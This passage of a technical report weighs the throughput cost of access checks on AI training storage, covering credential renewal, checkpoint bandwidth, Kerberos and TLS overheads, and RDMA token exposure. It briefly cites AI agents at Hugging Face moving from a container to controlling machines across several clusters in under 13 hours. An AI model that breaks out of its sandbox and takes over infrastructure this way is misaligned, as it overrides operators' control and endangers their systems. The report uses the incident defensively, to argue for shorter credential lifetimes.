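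An hour later, all the credentials expire together and every program tries to renew at once. If the 32,768 renewals were spread evenly over the hour, there would be only about nine per second. Programs can spread them out by renewing at a random time, say 30 to 50 minutes after receiving a credential, and waiting longer after each failed attempt. This would leave at least ten minutes to get through a brief outage before the old credential expired. A job that does not retry may crash, as happened with Beam.

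One program on each node could also fetch the credential for all of a job's processes on that node. This reduces the initial requests to 4,096, which the same service could handle in about four seconds. However, on a node shared by several customers, the program has to verify which container sent each request so that it doesn't give one customer's storage key to another.

Extending credential lifetimes from one hour to eight reduces the load further by cutting renewals to an eighth. It also lets jobs continue through longer outages, but a thief can then use a copied credential for up to eight hours. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code in one container to controlling machines in several clusters in under 13 hours, so an automated attacker could get further with an eight-hour key than with a one-hour key.

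## What access checks cost a training run in throughput

A common explanation for weak access control on training storage is that stronger checks would slow it down. Checkpoints are a good test of this claim because they are the largest writes in a training run, and the GPUs may sit idle until the writes finish.

### The bandwidth a checkpoint needs

Suppose a team trains a model with one trillion parameters, saves 12 bytes for each and wants every checkpoint to finish within a minute.

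```
size      = 1,000,000,000,000 parameters x 12 bytes = 12 TB
bandwidth = 12 TB / 60 s                            = 200 GB/s
```

The 12 bytes per weight are a 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, also 12 bytes each. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 14 bytes, because training software also saves the 2-byte copy it computes with, and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same minimum.

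Real checkpoints are closer to the higher figure. The 340-billion-parameter model that Degremont and Dauchy trained on Lustre produced checkpoints of 4.3 TiB, or 13.9 bytes per parameter, and Beam's checkpoints come to 15.4 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, the example needs 233 GB/s.

The one-minute target is less firm. On NVIDIA's system, a checkpoint took 90 seconds because only a few nodes wrote it, and the GPUs waited for it to finish. When the engineers simulated the same write from 48 nodes, it took 16 seconds and peaked at 275 GB/s. A trainer that copies its state to main memory and writes it out in the background, as Beam's does, could spend ten minutes on the write and would need only 20 GB/s.

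Some teams keep most of this traffic off shared storage. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a team that saves a 923-gigabyte checkpoint to the training node's own disk in about 70 seconds and accepts losing it if the node is replaced. Han and colleagues keep frequent small updates in the memory of the node and a neighbouring node, and send full copies to remote storage less often.

Reads can require more throughput than writes. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, writes peaked at 31 to 43 GB/s during checkpoints, while reads reached about 230 GB/s when a job started.

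### How often each check runs

The cost of a check depends mostly on how often it runs. The table shows this for the 12-terabyte checkpoint, which 1,024 nodes write to 96 storage servers in 4 MiB requests.

| The check runs | Examples | Work in the example | Processor time on the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per connection | Storage Scale's `AUTHONLY`, Lustre's `krb5n` on data servers | 98,304 handshakes | 2 seconds of one core per server, once |
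| Once per request | S3 signatures, `krb5` over NFS | 2.9 million checks | 1 core for the whole minute |
| On every byte | TLS, `krb5p` | 12 TB | 105 cores for the whole minute |

The first two rows assume 2 milliseconds per handshake and 20 microseconds per request, which are illustrative guesses. The last row uses a rate of 1.9 GB/s per core, derived from Ceph's published S3 upload tests, in which encryption used 2.57 extra cores for about 4.9 GB/s per server. Ceph does not say whether its core counts cover a whole server or one of several gateway programs on it. If they cover only one of several, the rate per core would be lower. Ceph's download figures imply a higher rate of about 6.6 GB/s per core.

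Encryption takes about 105 cores on each side, which is about one core on each of the 96 servers and a tenth of a core on each of the 1,024 client nodes. It becomes a heavy load when a few processors have to do all of it. A single node writing at 91 GiB/s, the speed NVIDIA measured from one Lustre client, would need about 52 cores for encryption alone.

Real software can also do much worse than this arithmetic, as NVIDIA's 85 percent loss on Lustre showed.

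### Kerberos over NFS

Microsoft tested Kerberos on Azure NetApp Files, a cloud NFS storage service, comparing each Kerberos mode with plain UIDs on one client and one NFSv4.1 volume. The workloads were small random reads and writes, large sequential ones, and metadata-heavy work like that of the version-control program git. Microsoft ran them at low and high load and published averages.

| Mode | What it adds | Throughput and operations per second | Added latency |
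|---|---|---|---|
| `krb5` | Proof of the user on each request | 53% lower | 0.2 ms |
| `krb5i` | Signed contents | 55% lower | 0.6 ms |
| `krb5p` | Encrypted contents | 77% lower | 1.6 ms |

Most of the throughput loss comes from switching to `krb5`, which does not process the file contents. Signing every byte with `krb5i` lowers throughput by only another two percentage points. If CPU time for cryptography were the limit, `krb5i` should have been much slower than `krb5`. A queue or lock in the client's Kerberos code would fit the results better, though Microsoft does not give a cause. Microsoft also does not publish the speeds behind the percentages, so it is unclear how fast the plain mount was.

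By contrast, NVIDIA lost no bandwidth with Lustre's `krb5n`, because the data servers do not check the user on each request.

Kerberos also conflicts with `nconnect`, a Linux option that speeds up NFS by spreading one mount over several connections. All the connections share one security session, and each message in it has a sequence number. With many connections, messages often arrive so far out of order that their numbers fall outside the range the server accepts. The client and server then discard the session, negotiate a new one and send the messages again. Microsoft recommends against combining the two, so a site that uses `nconnect` has to give it up to use Kerberos.

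### Encrypted connections to an object store

Ceph's tests of S3 over TLS used a 12-node cluster and show far smaller losses:

| Setting | Downloads | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| TLS, 4 MiB objects | 0.4% slower | 4.2% slower |
| TLS, 64 KiB objects | 5.2% slower | 10.7% slower |
| TLS handled by a separate proxy program, 4 MiB | about 27% slower | about 19% slower |

With large objects, the network limited the cluster and the processors had spare capacity, so encryption had little effect on speed even though it raised the gateways' processor use by 40 percent for downloads and 71 percent for uploads. With small objects, the processors were already the limit, so encryption reduced throughput. Moving the encryption into a proxy reduced throughput further because the proxy itself ran short of processor time.

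Encrypting the stored objects slowed downloads much more, by 45.5 percent. Ceph attributes this to the key server, which has to unlock a separate key for each object read. The figure needs confirming because, with the same number of client threads, a slowdown that large should have nearly doubled the time per download, but Ceph reports an increase of only 9 percent.

There is other evidence that calls to a key server add significant overhead. MinIO (2026) reports in its August release notes that it cut them from four or five per download to one, to reduce the overhead of encryption.

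### Small files and large checkpoints

Per-request checks mainly slow down access to small files, and per-byte checks mainly slow down access to large ones. Under the assumptions above, a core takes as long to check one request as to encrypt about 38 kilobytes, so encryption takes longer than the check only for requests above that size.

| Request size | Requests for 12 TB | Cores for checks | Cores for encryption |
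|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MiB | 2.9 million | 1 | 105 |
| 64 KiB | 183 million | 61 | 105 |
| 4 KiB | 2.9 billion | 977 | 105 |

Metadata operations are the extreme case because opening a file or reading its attributes moves almost no data. There is little to encrypt, but the server still has to check the request in full. Suppose a loader reads a million small images one after another, with three requests for each. Microsoft's figures for added latency imply an extra 10 minutes with `krb5` and 80 minutes with `krb5p`. With 64 reads at once, the delay shrinks to about 9 and 75 seconds, as long as the server can keep up.

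Opening a checkpoint's many files also requires metadata operations. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) count 204 files for a model with only 13 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, and warn that such numbers overload metadata servers. Checking access on every open adds to this existing bottleneck.

Access checks on small reads don't always limit throughput. Training NVIDIA's language model involved reading text in pieces under 4 KB, but at only about 3 MB/s. That is on the order of a thousand requests per second, which a single core could check.

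### What a whole run loses

Checkpoint figures from the 504-GPU cluster can be used to convert these percentages into lost training time. The cluster's 63 nodes each wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, and GPU work paused during the saves. At the later peak rate of 31 GB/s, one save takes about 41 seconds. The cluster saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days.

| Mount | One save | Extra time over 55 days | Share of the run |
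|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UIDs | 41 s | None | None |
| `krb5` | 86 s | 6.7 hours | 0.5% |
| `krb5i` | 90 s | 7.2 hours | 0.5% |
| `krb5p` | 177 s | 19.8 hours | 1.5% |

This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the whole cluster would slow down as much as Microsoft's single client did. Each node had to write only about 0.5 GB/s, which a client may manage even at half its top speed. Saving in the background would hide most of the remaining delay.

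Larger jobs, however, fail more often and therefore save more often. According to a Meta study cited in MinIO's *Introducing S3 over RDMA in AIStor*, hourly checkpoints are typical for larger jobs. At that rate, the same arithmetic gives a loss of 1.3 percent for `krb5` and 3.8 percent for `krb5p`, and an operator would notice the latter on a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

### Checking on one path and moving data on another

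Newer object stores avoid much of the throughput loss by separating the access check from the data transfer. The client sends a normal S3 request over HTTP, and the data moves by RDMA directly between the client's memory and the server's.

On a server with eight GPUs, MinIO read data into GPU memory by RDMA at 42.4 GB/s using less than one processor core, while a tuned HTTP client needed 68 cores to reach 39.4 GB/s. These are the vendor's own figures, but they suggest that ordinary network handling can take about three times as much processor time as encryption at Ceph's rate. The main loss from requiring TLS for file contents is therefore the ability to use RDMA.

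NVIDIA supplies the libraries for this design, called cuObject. Saving `step-5000/shard-0042` works roughly as follows:

1. The training program registers the GPU memory that holds the shard. It gets back a token, which tells another network card how to reach that memory.
2. It sends a signed S3 upload request with the token in a header, `x-amz-rdma-token`, and no contents.
3. The store verifies the signature and checks the policies.
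4. A storage server uses the token to read the shard directly out of GPU memory.
5. The store replies over HTTP that the transfer has finished.

Only the token connects the permission to the data. The storage server starts every transfer, so the client never gets a key to the store's memory, but the client's own memory is exposed. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone with a valid memory key and the matching address can read or write remote memory without further authentication. An attacker who copied the token in time and could reach the node over the RDMA network might therefore read the shard or overwrite a batch of training data as it arrived.

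The sample programs in MinIO's *Transfer Objects over RDMA* turn TLS off, so anyone who can watch the connection could copy the token. Teams that reuse the samples should turn TLS back on. Zhu and colleagues also recommend short-lived keys that cover as little memory as possible, and separate memory protection for each tenant.

The shard travels outside the encrypted connection, so TLS on the request does not protect it. The signature does not cover the shard either, because the request has no body to hash.

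Splitting the paths also makes it easier to perform steps in the wrong order. MinIO's code for RDMA uploads used to finish writing an object before verifying the signature, so a caller who knew only a user's access key ID could have written objects as that user. MinIO's ordinary uploads had the same kind of flaw in 2025. The company fixed the RDMA code before its stable release of 7 August 2026 and says no deployed release was exposed. But according to MinIO's *RDMA Acceleration*, test builds had included RDMA since 1 June, so sites that ran those builds may have been vulnerable.

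Amazon's fastest storage class, S3 Express One Zone, speeds up authorization by spreading the delay of one decision over many requests, much as the planned GSSIAM flavor would on Lustre. According to AWS's *CreateSession*, a client asks once for access to a bucket and receives temporary credentials, after which its requests need no other policies. Amazon's software renews the credentials every five minutes.

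Sessions make access control coarser. According to AWS Community, a session grants read access, write access or both to the entire bucket. A team that wants to confine each job to its own directory would probably need a separate bucket for each job.

### Speed or operational burden

The measurements support the claim that protection reduces throughput when a site signs and encrypts file contents on Lustre or over NFS. They also support it when a site depends on a fast transport that can't be combined with the protection, as with `nconnect` and Kerberos, or VAST's RDMA mounts and certificates. MinIO's customers face a similar choice between its RDMA build and its build for FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptography.

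TLS reduced Ceph's S3 throughput by at most 4.2 percent for large objects. Amazon requires TLS on S3 Express One Zone, a service it sells for its low latency (AWS, *Data protection and encryption*). On Lustre, authenticating machines and users does not reduce bandwidth, yet few sites do it.

Throughput does not explain the weakest defaults. Root squash on Lustre and root remapping on Storage Scale only replace one numeric ID with another, and WEKA's login requirement applies only when a client mounts the file system. None of the three adds work for each byte, yet the first two are off by default, and WEKA's was off by default in version 5.0.

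Operational burden explains these choices better. Administrators who described trouble with Kerberos and shared keys on Lustre wrote mostly about host names, full keyrings and expired tickets. Root squash can stop legitimate jobs from saving checkpoints. MinIO's August release fixed a fault in key rotation that left a store permanently unable to decrypt its user accounts and settings. The rotation job reported success, and the damage appeared only at the next refresh or restart.

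Such failures can easily waste more training time than the slowdown does. On the 504-GPU cluster, one expired credential that stopped training overnight for seven hours would lose about as much time as the `krb5` slowdown does over 55 days. A cautious operator may therefore have good reason, apart from speed, to avoid Kerberos.

Operators can measure how much a protection slows their own cluster by saving a checkpoint with it on and again with it off. The test should use as many nodes as the real job, because running one client at full speed exaggerates the slowdown from encryption and cannot reveal an overloaded metadata or key server.
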